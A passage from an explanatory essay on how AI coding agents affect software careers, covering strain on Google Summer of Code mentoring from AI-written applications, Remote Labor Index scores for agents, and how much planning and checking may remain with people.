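Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that agents multiply what an experienced engineer can do but don't replace the experience. This engineer learned to spot a bad specification through years of work at the bank, probably including the kind of task that the agents now do. A firm that cuts three junior posts saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experienced engineers appears years later and partly affects other firms. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others.

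### Fewer ways for beginners to show what they can do

Contributing to open-source software is another way into the profession, because anyone can do it and employers can see the result. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source projects with an experienced mentor, and over 1,000 organisations have taken part since 2005. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues read the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

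Projects used to set small tasks for applicants, and a good solution suggested that the applicant could program. Now it may show only that the applicant has access to a model. One mentor received proposals that still contained the model's message to the applicant, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant with a sound proposal, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A third asked contributors to explain their changes and got an AI-generated answer.

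Mentors therefore spend more time checking and less time teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could not handle the work. Others banned AI for some purposes, but mentors then had to prove who had written what, which they found close to impossible. Requiring contributors to understand their work proved more practical, since a mentor can ask for an explanation, which is also a way of teaching.

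The study shows strain on the programme but doesn't measure how many beginners the programme has turned away. People with complaints are more likely to write to a mailing list, and Xing and colleagues interviewed no newcomers. Some mentors found AI helpful for getting newcomers started and for first reviews of their code. Still, employers reading job applications have the same difficulty as the mentors, and most can't spend a summer getting to know each candidate.

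### How long will people do the planning and checking?

In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. That division could change quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The projects include many kinds of work besides programming. The best agent scored 2.5% in 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

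By the earlier break-even rule, a model with a 2.5% success rate on a 20-hour project saves time only if specifying the work and checking it take less than half an hour, which is hardly enough to read the result. At a success rate of 41.3%, the limit is more than eight hours.

If the odds of success kept growing as fast as they did over those 13 months, the score would reach about 95% by the end of 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on only two scores, and the projects that agents still fail may be much harder than the rest.

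Even a score of 95% on the index would leave some of the work to people. The index tests everything between a client's finished brief and the judgement of the result, including planning decisions such as which approach to take, but not whether an agent can decide what is worth making. Agents can help with the brief by questioning the client, as in the SWE-Clar test, but that won't uncover a need the client doesn't know about.

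Checking may be harder to hand over when mistakes are serious, because someone has to be accountable for them. It may also become harder to do well, since people may rely too heavily on the models as faults become rarer.

In the index, the work left to people mostly requires knowing what the software is for, and the van manager knows that without being a programmer. Programmers could therefore lose work even if people keep the planning role. If agents cut the labour in the earlier example from 500 hours per program to 50, programmers would keep their 100,000 hours only if customers bought 2,000 programs a year, 20 times as many as at the start.
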